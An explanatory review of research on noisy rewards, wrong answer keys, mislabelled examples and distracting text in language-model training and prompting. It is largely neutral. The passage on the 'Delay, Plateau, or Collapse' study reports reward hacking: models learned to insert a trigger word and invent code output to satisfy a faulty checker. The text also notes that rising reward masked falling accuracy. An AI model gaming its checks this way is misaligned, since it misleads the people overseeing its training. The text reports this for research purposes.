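The gains depended heavily on the model. Wrong and random rewards rarely helped Llama and OLMo models and sometimes made them worse. Even for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, rewards not based on the right answer changed the score on AIME 2025, a competition newer than the model, by only −0.4 to 4.5 points.

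Shao and colleagues traced part of the gain to the model's existing habit of writing Python code as part of its reasoning, although nothing ran the code. Before this training, it wrote code in 65% of its answers. Those answers were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the rest. After training with wrong or random rewards, the share with code exceeded 90%. Making the model begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its accuracy to 64.4% without any training. But if answers with and without code had each stayed as accurate as before, a rise from 65% to 90% would have added only about 8 points, so other changes must have contributed too.

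Gains from random rewards are harder to explain because every attempt has an expected advantage of zero. Shao and colleagues point to clipping, a rule that limits how far an update can change a token's probability. With a limit of 20%, a token with probability 0.05 stops gaining at 0.06, while a token with probability 0.9 can never reach its limit of 1.08. Random increases and decreases therefore don't cancel, and the model drifts towards what it already does most often. Without clipping, random rewards gave no reliable improvement. In a 2026 revision, they add that these gains do not reflect genuine improvements in capability.

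*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) proposes another explanation, that the model had seen the test problems in pretraining. The main evidence, as reported in Gupta and Joshi's review of 58 studies, *Checking the Checkers* (2026), is that Qwen2.5-Math-7B, given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, could reconstruct the rest 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. The review also describes a challenge from *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025), which argues that the clipping effect is too small to carry a learning signal and finds gains in models outside the Qwen family. Gupta and Joshi regard the question as open.

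### Right answers in the wrong key

A more basic problem with the result for wrong answers is that many of those answers were right. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, examined 20 random items from Shao and colleagues' wrong key and found that eight had correct answers. Some problems had several valid answers, but the original key listed only one. In other cases, the checking program had failed to match the original key's answer to the same answer in a different notation.

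Zhu and Kang cleaned the data in four steps:

1. They asked GPT-5 Pro for every correct answer to each problem.
2. A program compared the supposedly wrong answer with this list.
3. GPT-5 judged whether the answers that passed as wrong were equivalent to any on the list.
4. They inspected 100 of these judgements by hand, revised the instructions to GPT-5 when they found mistakes, and repeated the check on a new sample.

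The final sample contained no errors, which puts the judge's error rate below about 3% with 95% confidence. An error by GPT-5 Pro in the first step could remove a wrong answer unnecessarily, but this would only make the dataset smaller.

The procedure removed 16.4% of the items and left 12,769 problems. Zhu and Kang say at least 16% of the answers were right, and the share may have been higher. If it had been exactly 16.4%, a random sample of 20 answers would contain eight or more right ones only about 1% of the time.

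### Results with the cleaned key

Zhu and Kang then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the cleaned data. When every answer in the key was wrong, the model scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 than with a correct key, 10.0 points lower on AIME problems and 8.5 points lower on problems from AMC, an easier competition. It did no better than a model rewarded for any answer in the required format.

Shao and colleagues found a gap of only 5 points on MATH-500. Cleaning the key probably explains much of the difference between the two studies, but Zhu and Kang also trained for about 600 steps instead of 300. With the wrong key, accuracy peaked around step 200 and then declined, so the longer training may have widened the gap.

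Training with a key that was only 10% wrong lowered scores by an average of 1.5 points across five tests. The average loss grew to 9.8 points when the whole key was wrong. Reasoning traces also became shorter, by 5.2% to 23.9%. On AIME problems, their average length fell from 1,343 tokens with a correct key to 932 with a wholly wrong one. Zhu and Kang take this as a sign of weaker reasoning, although a shorter trace is not necessarily worse.

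The damage was clearer when the model had several attempts at each problem. The share of problems it solved at least once was then up to 6.1 percentage points lower than before training on the wrong key, although its accuracy with a single attempt had risen slightly. Training had evidently made some answers more common and others, including correct ones, too rare to appear.

Zhu and Kang call the cause a "confirmation bias loop". The wrong answers came from the model itself, so it could easily produce them again. During training, its output became less varied, but its average reward was 149% higher than with a correct key, so a developer who watched only the reward would have thought training was going well.

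Replacing the right answers with random whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 was even worse, leaving accuracy 6.7 to 27.8 points below the untrained model's. Each problem had one fixed, meaningless answer, whereas in Shao and colleagues' random rewards, chance decided separately whether each attempt earned a reward. Most of these random keys should be inactive, so lucky guesses may have caused the collapse by having a large effect. If one of 16 attempts matches the key, the formula gives that attempt an advantage of 3.87.

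Random wrong answers do less damage when enough of the answer key is correct. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) reports good results after small random changes to 60% of the answers. When 90% were changed, about 120 correct answers remained, yet the model did worse than one trained on a single correct example.

### Human mistakes in database queries

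Zhu and Kang also tested human mistakes that had not been introduced for research. The BIRD dataset pairs questions in ordinary language with database queries that should return the answers. In a random sample of 600 items, 372 needed correction. One researcher proposed each correction and another checked it.

The researchers trained five models, with 32 billion to 685 billion weights, on either the original or the corrected sample. An attempt earned a reward if its query returned the same result as the stored one. On a separate, corrected test set, the models trained on the original items scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower than those trained on the corrected items. This is stronger evidence that wrong keys matter in practice than the mathematics results are, because the errors were natural and the models came from several families. Training was still of some use although 62% of the items in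 the original key had errors. Some of the faulty queries may still have returned the right result.

### The theory of noisy checks

Other studies had found that RLVR tolerates many errors, and a simple theory explains when it should. Suppose a check fails to reward right answers at rate FN (false negatives) and rewards wrong ones at rate FP (false positives). A right attempt then earns a reward with probability 1 − FN and a wrong one with probability FP. The difference between them is

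J = 1 − FN − FP

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, show that the average advantage of right attempts exceeds that of wrong ones by J/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. These are two cases in which half of the attempts are right:

| | Above the threshold | Below the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| FN | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| FP | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Chance of reward, right attempt | 80% | 40% |
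| Chance of reward, wrong attempt | 10% | 50% |
| J | 0.7 | −0.1 |
| Advantage gap, J/σ | 1.41 | −0.20 |

With a perfect check, the gap would be 2. Right answers become more common in the first case, though more slowly, and less common in the second. In both cases, 45% of all attempts earn a reward, so the average reward at the start of training would not distinguish them.

Rad and colleagues describe the change over time in the probability p of a wrong attempt:

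dp/dt = −η (J/σ) p²(1 − p)²

Here η is the learning rate. p falls towards zero if J is positive, rises towards one if J is negative, and does not change systematically if J is zero. A model that never finds the right answer has p = 1 and cannot learn from any key. In theory, as long as J is positive, errors affect how fast the model learns but not the final value of p. At J = 0.5, training takes about twice as many steps.

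In experiments with a 3-billion-weight Qwen model on Python problems, accuracy rose when J was positive and fell when it was negative, as predicted. But when training is limited, slower learning also means a lower final score. Gupta and Joshi report that the model reached 20.8% with clean rewards. At J = 0.3, it reached 16.0% when most of the errors were unrewarded right answers and 14.6% when most were rewarded wrong ones. J therefore does not fully measure the harm, since rewarding wrong answers does more harm than failing to reward right ones.

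Meeting the threshold also doesn't guarantee that training will work for a particular model. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment by Ang Lv and colleagues that reversed the rewards on 40% of questions, which makes J equal to 0.2. Qwen2.5 7B still reached 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% without errors. Llama 3.1 8B collapsed when the rewards were reversed on only 30% of questions, even though J was 0.4.

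### Independent flips and repeated mistakes

The theory applies to errors that occur independently of what the model writes. If 30% of rewards are flipped at random, a right answer still earns a reward in 70% of attempts and a wrong answer in only 30%, a difference that becomes clear over many attempts. If a problem's answer key is wrong and stays the same across attempts, the right answer never earns a reward.

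For a single problem with a wrong key, every right answer goes unrewarded, so FN is 1. If a share s of the model's wrong attempts matches the key, FP is s and J is −s. If the model never matches the key, J is 0 and the problem provides no signal. If the key is the model's most common wrong answer and 60% of its wrong attempts give it, J is −0.6, and training on the problem strongly favours that answer.

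By this calculation, training on an answer key made entirely of the model's own wrong answers should have destroyed its accuracy, but the accuracy of Zhu and Kang's model with one attempt per problem stayed slightly above its starting point. The theory treats each problem separately, but an update on one problem also affects others. A trace that ends in the model's most common wrong answer may contain many correct steps, as in the wrong solutions that Yu and colleagues used for fine-tuning, and rewarding the trace reinforces those steps too.

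Even random flips differ in their effects. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B on Python problems and reversed either the test results of a whole group of attempts or those of single attempts. Reversing a whole group turns every advantage A into −A. If this happens with probability p, the expected advantage is

(1 − p)A + p(−A) = (1 − 2p)A

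Ignoring clipping, the average update keeps the right direction as long as p is below one half. Final scores were within about 1 point of the clean result with up to 20% of groups reversed and within about 2 points at 30%, but the uncertainty was larger than these differences. The model's best score was 0.864 with 10% of individual attempts reversed, compared with 0.891 with 10% of whole groups reversed and 0.900 without errors.

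Suppose all eight attempts at an easy problem are correct. Reversing all eight rewards leaves them equal, so the group still provides no training signal. Reversing only one reward gives that correct attempt an advantage of −2.65 and the others +0.38, so a single error creates a strong signal where there should be none.

A model can also exploit errors in the program that checks its answers. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained small models on decimal sums with a check that accepted any answer containing a certain word. When the word was "Certainly", the model mostly added it to correct reasoning, and its accuracy stopped improving early. When the word was "python", the model wrote code followed by an invented result, and its accuracy fell almost to zero. Gupta and Joshi give the final scores as 64.3% with "Certainly" and 0.6% with "python", compared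 with 85.6% with a correct check.

The initial value of J would not have predicted this. A check that wrongly accepts only a rare kind of answer starts with a J close to 1, but FP rises as the model learns to produce that kind of answer. Wrongly rejecting answers was much less harmful. When the check rejected every answer in English, a Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at arithmetic.

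Still, an error can repeat without doing much damage. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) points out that a weak software test accepts the same wrong program every time, so its errors do not average out as random errors do. But in one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, weak tests raised the training reward by 8.37 points and barely changed accuracy on new problems. The model had not learned to produce more of the wrong programs that passed.

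### Correcting the updates

A developer can in principle correct for random errors if their rates are known. Replacing each reward r with (r − FP)/J gives right attempts an average reward of 1 and wrong ones an average of 0. In the first case in the table, a reward of 1 becomes 1.29 and a reward of 0 becomes −0.14, so right attempts average 0.8 × 1.29 − 0.2 × 0.14 ≈ 1. GRPO's division by the standard deviation would cancel this change, so published methods apply their corrections after that step.

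One of these methods, forward correction, uses only the rate at which right answers go unrewarded. Gupta and Joshi report that it raised a score from 20.4 to 31.2 when the check rejected right answers in certain formats. When the errors came from real checking programs, the gain was only 1.2 to 2.8 points.

Zhu and Kang tested forward correction with half of the answers in the key wrong and gave it the true error rate. They also tested four general improvements to GRPO, which change how it limits updates, weights attempts or selects problems. None of the five methods gained more than 2 points over ordinary GRPO on all the tests, and all remained 3.1 to 7.3 points below GRPO with a correct key. On the database queries, models trained with forward correction scored 5.1 to 16.3 points below those trained on corrected items. An overall error rate does not identify which problems have wrong keys,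 so forward correction cannot use it to reverse an update that favours the wrong answer.

### Correcting the key during training

Yang and colleagues try to correct the answer key itself. Their method, Online Label Refinement, records the model's most common answer to each problem every time training returns to it. After several passes through the data, this answer replaces the one in the key if its share of the model's attempts has been rising and it was the most common answer in more of the earlier passes than any other.

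The method relies on Yang and colleagues' observation that, early in training, the model improved on problems with wrong answer keys almost as fast as on those with right ones, because what it learned from the right keys carried over. Later, its progress on the problems with wrong keys fell behind. The method tries to replace wrong keys before this happens.

They tested it on Qwen3 4B with 800 mathematics problems. For inactive errors, they used answers that the model was unlikely to give. For active errors, they took wrong answers from the model's current attempts. The table gives average scores on six mathematics tests, on which the untrained model scored 24.8%:

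| Share of key wrong | Inactive errors, GRPO | Inactive errors, with repair | Active errors, GRPO | Active errors, with repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.5% | 44.9% | 38.2% | 44.0% |
| 30% | 38.7% | 44.4% | 37.0% | 38.7% |
| 50% | 36.1% | 44.9% | 35.5% | 41.9% |
| 70% | 36.8% | 38.9% | 35.0% | 37.2% |
| 90% | 36.2% | 37.4% | 21.7% | 25.1% |

The repair helped in every case, by an average of 3.6 points for inactive errors and 3.9 for active ones. It gained 5.8 points with 10% active errors, 1.7 with 30% and 6.4 with 50%, which suggests that results vary considerably between runs. With 90% active errors, ordinary training made the model worse, and the repair only brought it back to about its starting point.

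When half of the key was actively wrong, more than 90% of the replacement answers were right. Selecting problems with a low training loss, a common remedy in image classification, lowered the score by 17.4 points. In RLVR, a low loss often means that all attempts earned the same reward, so it is weak evidence that the key is right.

The method can't correct a key while the model's most common answer is wrong. In Zhu and Kang's data, the wrong key was the most common answer, so the method would at first keep it. It could correct the key only if training on other problems made the right answer more common. Yang and colleagues' errors were easier to repair in this respect, because the model's most common answer could still be right. *DE-Venus* (2026) describes a later version that replaces a key only if the new answer beats it by a set margin. This prevents some bad replacements but doesn't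 help when the most common answer is wrong.

Checks from outside the model avoid this problem but require more resources. Egashira and colleagues alternated their faulty check with a correct one. Using the correct check every ten steps was enough when accuracy had merely stopped improving, but preventing the collapse with "python" required it every second step. For wrong stored answers, the only remedy Gupta and Joshi found to work was verifying the answers again and correcting them before training.

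## The same wrong examples in training and in a prompt

Wrong worked solutions and wrong answer keys harm a model during training, but wrongly labelled examples can also reach it through the prompt. The sensitivity figures for GPT2-Large come from Wang and colleagues, who compared fine-tuning and prompting with the same 16 examples. They replaced 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the labels with wrong ones.

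The full experiment covered three models and six text-classification tasks. Three tasks had two possible labels, such as positive or negative for a film review. The others had three, four and six labels. The scores are macro-F1, which is the average of a model's scores on each label. Both missed cases and false alarms lower a label's score.

| Model and method | All labels right | All labels wrong | Drop |
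|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-Large, fine-tuned | 47.1 | 28.9 | 18.2 |
| GPT2-Large, prompted | 37.9 | 29.4 | 8.5 |
| GPT2-XL, fine-tuned | 45.6 | 28.0 | 17.6 |
| GPT2-XL, prompted | 40.0 | 33.5 | 6.5 |
| GPT-J, fine-tuned | 44.8 | 25.4 | 19.4 |
| GPT-J, prompted | 47.3 | 29.4 | 17.9 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that prompting is less sensitive to wrong labels than fine-tuning. In the two smaller models, wrong labels reduce performance less than half as much in the prompt as in the fine-tuning data. In GPT-J, the largest model, with about 6 billion weights, prompting's advantage shrinks to 1.5 points.

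### Scores close to guessing

These averages hide a large difference between the kinds of task. The next table gives the drop from all labels right to all labels wrong:

| Model | Two labels, fine-tuned | Two labels, prompted | More labels, fine-tuned | More labels, prompted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-Large | 7.5 | 12.8 | 28.8 | 4.2 |
| GPT2-XL | 6.4 | 2.9 | 28.9 | 10.1 |
| GPT-J | 8.9 | 16.2 | 30.0 | 19.7 |

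Most of the prompt's advantage comes from the tasks with more than two labels. On the two-label tasks, wrong labels did more harm in the prompt than in training for two of the three models.

The two-label results are hard to interpret, though, because neither method taught the models much. Even when every example was right, the models scored between 46.3 and 54.0, and random guessing scores about 50 if the labels are equally common.

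A similar problem affects GPT2-Large on the other tasks. Guessing would score about 25 there, and the prompted model scored only 21.9 with correct labels, so there was little performance for wrong labels to damage. The fine-tuned model fell from 42.6 with correct labels to 13.8 with wrong ones, well below guessing. It may have learned the wrong labels, although a model that gives the same answer to everything would also score very low.

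The fairest comparison is probably GPT-J on the tasks with more than two labels, because both methods started at nearly the same score, 42.4 for fine-tuning and 40.6 for prompting. Wrong labels lowered the score by 30.0 points with fine-tuning and 19.7 with prompting, a clear advantage for prompting. The two-label tasks showed the opposite pattern, which is why the two methods nearly tie in GPT-J's overall average.

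Sixteen examples is an ordinary number for a prompt but very few for fine-tuning. With thousands of examples, random errors can average out, so the experiment may make fine-tuning look more fragile than it is. Wrong labels still matter in newer work on training. *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026) cites a study by Li and Sen in which such labels harmed fine-tuned language models more than typing or grammatical mistakes did.

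The models are also old, dating from 2019 to 2021. *Comparing the Learning Dynamics of In-Context Learning and Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (Confavreux, Singh and colleagues, 2026) revisits the comparison between the two ways of learning a task, but nobody seems to have repeated the full test of wrong labels with current models.

### Random labels and reversed labels

A year before this experiment, wrong labels in prompts had seemed almost harmless. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) gave six language models 16 examples of a task and replaced every label with a random one. Across 26 datasets, scores usually fell by no more than 5 points, with an average loss of 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple-choice tasks.

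Other changes to the examples hurt performance more. Replacing the example texts with unrelated sentences lowered scores by 3 to 16 points in three of four settings. Replacing the labels with random English words lowered scores by 5 to 16 points when the model had to predict the label directly. Min and colleagues concluded that examples help mainly by showing what kind of text to expect, which labels are possible and how to format an answer.

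With two possible labels, a label drawn at random is right half the time. When Min and colleagues made every label wrong, GPT-J lost nearly 10 points in classification but still did better than with no examples.

In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues (2023) swapped the two labels, such as "positive" and "negative", in the examples they put in prompts. Each prompt had 16 examples per label. Swapping every label cut the accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 from 90.3% to 22.5%. The accuracy of small models barely changed, and that of the original GPT-3 models never fell far below chance.

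| Experiment | Model | Labels in the prompt | Change in score (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Min and colleagues | Average of several models | 16, random | −2.6 |
| Min and colleagues | GPT-J | 16, all wrong | nearly −10 |
| Wang and colleagues | GPT-J | 16, all wrong | −17.9 |
| Wei and colleagues | text-davinci-002 | 32, all reversed | −67.8 |

The two GPT-J results come from mostly different tasks. Min and colleagues also scored each label by the probability of the text given that label, rather than the probability of the label given the text. This scoring method may explain part of the gap.

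A large drop in accuracy can be a sign that a model is good at learning from its examples. A model that scored 90.3% with the normal labels would score 9.7% if it learned the reversed rule perfectly, so text-davinci-002 followed most of the reversal. Following the reversal is a failure if the labels are mistakes, but not if a company uses "positive" to mean a complaint.

Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, found that random labels almost always made predictions worse when prompting worked at all. They suggest four reasons why Min and colleagues saw so little harm. First, accuracy doesn't change when a model becomes less confident in the right label but still ranks it most probable, so Kossen and colleagues measured the probabilities themselves. Second, the harm grew as they added examples, and Min and colleagues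 normally stopped at 16. Third, larger models were affected more, and only one of Min and colleagues' models had more than 20 billion weights. Fourth, some of the earlier scores may have been close to guessing.

Kossen and colleagues also dispute the idea that large models can fully override their stored knowledge. The models they tested, including some smaller ones, partly learned reversed labels. But the models remained less certain than with normal labels, and their predictions stopped improving before the prompt was full. When the labels changed from normal to reversed halfway through the prompt, the models leaned towards the reversed rule, because the examples nearest the question had more influence.

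Later training can change this balance. Wei and colleagues found that when the labels in the prompt were reversed, the accuracy of Google's PaLM against the original labels fell as low as 31%, while versions fine-tuned to follow instructions never fell below guessing. That fine-tuning used labels with their ordinary meanings, which probably strengthened the link between the word "positive" and positive text. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) reports that further fine-tuning with arbitrary symbols as labels restored the ability to follow reversed labels. A model that handles accidental mistakes well may therefore be worse at learning an unusual but intended rule.

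### Weighing the examples against stored knowledge

A Bayesian account of in-context learning explains why consistent reversal does so much more than an even mix of right and wrong labels. In the version that a Stanford AI Lab post describes, the model has learned many possible tasks in pretraining, and the examples are evidence about which one the prompt contains. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, use the standard formula for comparing two possibilities, c and c′, after seeing the prompt x:

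p(c | x) / p(c′ | x) = [p(c) / p(c′)] × [p(x | c) / p(x | c′)]

The first ratio on the right is the odds before any examples are given. These odds come from training. The second ratio is how much better one possibility predicts the examples than the other does.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model starts with a 1% probability that the labels are reversed and a 99% probability that they are normal, and that each example favours the rule it fits by 9 to 1. After three reversed examples, the odds that the labels are reversed are (1/99) × 9³ ≈ 7.4 to 1, or a probability of 88%.

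| Reversed examples in a row | Probability that the labels are reversed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 1 | 8% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 88% |
| 4 | 99% |

A normal example divides the odds by 9, so an even mix of normal and reversed labels leaves the probability at 1%, however long the prompt is. In a two-label task, random labels are on average an even mix. This fits the small losses Min and colleagues found with random labels and the large losses Wei and colleagues found with reversed labels.

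The calculation leaves out a third possibility, that the labels have nothing to do with the text. Suppose its starting probability is also 1%. Under the normal rule, a right label has probability 0.9 and a wrong one 0.1, so a pair with one of each has probability 0.09. Under random labelling, the same pair has probability 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. After eight such pairs, the probability that the labels are random rises to about 97%. Random labels should therefore do more harm in longer prompts, as Kossen and colleagues found.

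Real models don't follow the illustration exactly. With a quarter of the labels wrong, a model should still strongly favour the normal rule, yet GPT-J lost 5.3 points in Wang and colleagues' experiment. Bigelow and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B up to 128 examples of yes-or-no answers that matched a persona, such as a narcissist. A fitted version of the formula predicted the model's behaviour on held-out data with an average correlation of 0.98 across five personas. In their version, each further example adds less evidence than the one before, unlike in the illustration.

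Other tests give conflicting results on how closely language models follow Bayes' rule. *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (Gupta, Corona and colleagues, 2025) tested models on biased coins and found that they updated broadly as they should, and that their errors came mainly from poor starting probabilities. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) used a wider range of problems and found that models generally violate Bayes' rule.

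Part of the explanation may be whether the model reasons before answering. *Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?* (Nguyen, Jiang and Kong, 2026) tested recent models on a task with numbers scattered around an unknown mean. The prompt gave a few of the numbers, a precise statement about the mean, and a warning that the statement had a 10% chance of being wrong. The paper measured the statement's value as the number of extra examples that would reduce the error by the same amount.

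For an ideal Bayesian predictor, the statement was worth 34.6 examples if it was always right and only 5.0 with the 10% chance of error. For a predictor that accepted the 10% figure but never checked the statement against the numbers, it would have been worth 0.3. GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.6 matched the ideal predictor's 5.0 with reasoning enabled, but got about 1 without it. Current models can therefore use good examples to discount a false statement in the same prompt, at least when they reason first and the prompt says how likely an error is, which few real prompts do.

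### Errors in training that help with errors in prompts

Because the starting probabilities come from training, a model trained on data with errors may handle a flawed prompt better. In *Exploring the Robustness of In-Context Learning with Noisy Labels*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers, the type of network behind language models, to infer a linear function from examples in the prompt. They trained some models on exact values and others on values with random noise. When the test prompts were very noisy, the models trained on noise made smaller errors. On clean prompts they did about as well as the others, except for the smallest model, which did worse.

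Nguyen and colleagues found a related effect in small networks that received a description of each task. If 10% of the descriptions in training had been irrelevant, a network gave descriptions a weight of about 0.88, even in a test where every description was right. The lower weight reduced the benefit of the good descriptions. The networks could not distinguish reliable descriptions from unreliable ones by the descriptions alone, so the weight depended on how often descriptions had been right in training.

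A model doesn't always need training on noisy data to cope with wrong labels in a prompt. *Investigation into In-Context Learning Capabilities of Transformers* (2026) describes small models that classified new cases correctly when 20% of the labels in the prompt were reversed, and generalised well in one case with 40%. The tasks were simple and mathematical, so the results show what a transformer can learn but don't establish how a chatbot will respond to a prompt that contains errors.

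### Wrong steps in worked examples

A prompt can contain worked solutions as well as labels. *Can Language Models Perform Robust Reasoning in Chain-of-thought Prompting with Noisy Rationales?* (Zhou, Tao and colleagues, 2024) inserts extra steps into such solutions while leaving the questions and final answers correct. One task is addition in base 9, which uses only the digits 0 to 8. In the example 86 + 57 = 154, a correct solution adds 6 and 7 to get 13 in base 10, then converts the result to base 9. The altered solution includes the line "13+8=21" after that sum but never uses it.

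Each prompt had three examples with eight correct steps each. The researchers added either wrong steps like this one or irrelevant facts, such as the names of the oceans. These are GPT-3.5's scores on new base-9 sums:

| Steps added to each example | Irrelevant steps | Wrong steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 46.4% | 46.4% |
| 2 | 39.3% | 23.2% |
| 4 | 30.3% | 10.1% |
| 6 | 26.6% | 6.0% |

Without any examples, the model scored 7.2%, so six wrong steps removed all the benefit of the examples. Google's Gemini Pro was more accurate but just as vulnerable: its score fell from 88.0% to 21.2% with four wrong steps.

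The inserted line is wrong mainly because it doesn't belong in the calculation, since 13 + 8 is 21 in ordinary arithmetic. It may do so much damage because it looks like part of the method. All three examples then appear to teach an extra addition, and the model has little knowledge of base 9 to counter them. Accuracy fell from 11.3% with one flawed example to 5.7% with five.

The model did much better when the examples showed a sound method for a different question. Zhou and colleagues swapped the questions among the three examples, so that each was paired with the solution to another, and accuracy fell only from 46.4% to 45.5%. The exact pairing mattered little, as with the labels in Min and colleagues' experiment. The model seems to have used the examples to learn the procedure.

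A majority vote over several attempts can remove random mistakes, but it helped little when the prompt contained wrong steps. It raised accuracy from 46.4% to 61.5% with clean examples but only from 6.0% to 7.5% with six wrong steps. The attempts all start from the same flawed prompt, so they are likely to share its errors.

A single clean example helped much more. Zhou and colleagues had the model compare it with each flawed example, rewrite the flawed one, and keep only rewrites that still reached the known answer. This method, which also used voting, raised accuracy with six wrong steps to 48.4%.

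These results look worse than those from fine-tuning, where wrong worked solutions often gave most of the benefit of right ones. But the two sets of experiments used different models, tasks and errors, so they don't show that errors in a prompt harm reasoning more than errors in training data. The drop was smaller on some other tasks. At the highest level of error, GPT-3.5's score fell from 45.7% to 28.3% on questions about family relations, and from 32.7% to 22.7% on translating commands into symbols. A current model may need no examples for these tasks, in which case the best remedy for bad examples is to leave them out.

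### Correct examples that lower accuracy

Examples can do harm even when they contain no errors. In *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026) gave models 32 film-review sentences with correct labels. They then replaced some with edited versions and updated the labels to match. For instance, "I can say, given my experience, that this film is wonderful" is positive but becomes negative when "can" is changed to "can't". They did not edit the test sentences.

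With all 32 examples edited, Llama 3.1 8B fell from 98.2% to 66.0% and Llama 2 7B from 96.4% to 56.9%. The largest Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 models were almost unaffected. Putting neutral sentences such as "The sun rises in the east" in the same positions did only mild damage, so losing ordinary examples can't explain most of the drop.

Qiu and colleagues suggest that the model treats the reversal of meaning as part of the task. The Bayesian account helps explain this. An example that pairs "wonderful" with "negative" fits both the intended rule, which is to label the meaning of the sentence, and a false rule, which is to reverse whatever the most emotional word suggests. An ordinary example fits only the intended rule, which may be why a few of them helped so much. With 28 edited examples in random positions and four ordinary ones, Llama 3.1 8B scored 88.6%.

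The effect was smaller in logic problems, where the altered examples contained distracting facts and shuffled premises. On the hardest problems, Llama 3.1 8B scored 57.8% with unaltered examples, 51.9% with altered ones and 53.0% with no examples. Gemma 4 31B scored 85.9%, 84.6% and 87.3% respectively, so even the unaltered examples didn't help it.

Fine-tuning can also suffer when the examples are correct but poorly chosen. In a second experiment, Wang and colleagues kept every label right but made some labels much rarer than others. In the two-label tasks, the most uneven sets had 15 examples of one label and one of the other. Compared with nearly balanced sets, the most uneven sets lowered GPT-J's average score by 14.6 points when used for fine-tuning and by 4.7 points when used in the prompt. The fine-tuning drop was three quarters as large as the drop from making every label wrong.

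## Irrelevant or garbled text in the question

Text in a prompt can change a model's answer even when it contains no mistakes. Zhou and colleagues found that irrelevant steps in worked examples lowered GPT-3.5's accuracy. Irrelevant text can also appear in the question itself. The facts the model needs are then all correct, but they are badly written or mixed with useless details or unrelated documents.

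In the best-known test of this, *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 word problems from GSM8K into templates and made 50 versions of each with new names and numbers. They also made versions with an added clause that sounds relevant but doesn't affect the answer. In one, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, because the smaller kiwis still count, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five smaller ones and answered 185.

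| Model | Original problems | New names and numbers | With added clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0% | 80.7% | 18.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 87.0% | 79.1% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 63.1% |
| o1-mini | 93.0% | 94.5% | 66.0% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 77.4% |

Several models still failed when the prompt included eight worked solutions to versions of the same problem with different numbers and without the extra clause. Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that language models match a question to patterns in their training data rather than really reason. A model trained on many examples in which "but five of them" is followed by a subtraction would subtract here too.

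### Changed numbers

Some of the smaller drops, where only names and numbers changed, may be due to chance. Mirzadeh and colleagues' significance test treated each model's score on the 100 original problems as exact. But a score of 85% on 100 problems has a standard error of about √(0.85 × 0.15 / 100), or 3.6 points, so Phi-3-mini's fall of 4.3 points is weak evidence of a real decline. *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (ICLR Blogposts, 2025) criticised these statistics. Mirzadeh and colleagues defend their test but acknowledge that their results are not significant under the critics' assumptions.

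Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, tested 20 of the original 25 models again, using this formula for the chance of a correct answer:

log-odds(correct) = a + bV + cγ + u

V is 1 for a new version of a problem and 0 for the original. The term u is the difficulty of the underlying problem, which all its versions share. γ measures the size of the numbers as the sum of the base-10 logarithms of all whole numbers written as digits. For the kiwi problem, γ is log 44 + log 58 ≈ 3.4, and changing 44 to 440 would raise it by 1.

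Without γ in the formula, b was significantly different from zero for only 8 of the 20 models. The new versions also had larger numbers than the originals, and with γ included, b was no longer significant for four of those eight. When the models wrote Python code and left the calculation to a computer, the size of the numbers no longer had a significant effect, which suggests that some of the failures were in arithmetic. For two models, Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral 7B, the researchers found no explanation other than copied patterns.

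All 20 models were older and had fewer than 30 billion weights. More recent models can also do worse on altered problems. *GSM-SEM* (2026) reports lower scores for 14 models on versions that change a problem's meaning, but such changes could make the problem harder.

### Clauses that might matter

Długosz and colleagues did not test the added clauses, which had caused by far the largest drops. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) describes a March 2026 rerun of that part. Mirzadeh and colleagues had not released their problems with added clauses, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote new clauses for 945 problems. GPT-5.5 then judged whether each clause was irrelevant, and only 117 passed.

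In one clause that passed, four of the boys were siblings of some of the girls, which doesn't change any count. In one that failed, three of a basketball player's baskets were later confirmed as two-pointers instead of three-pointers, which could well change the total.

With all 945 clauses, scores fell by almost as much as in 2024. With only the 117 that passed, they fell by 0 to 2 points, which is indistinguishable from no change. The result held for Claude Opus 4.6, the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, and the 2024 version of GPT-4o, so progress since 2024 can't explain why the drop disappeared.

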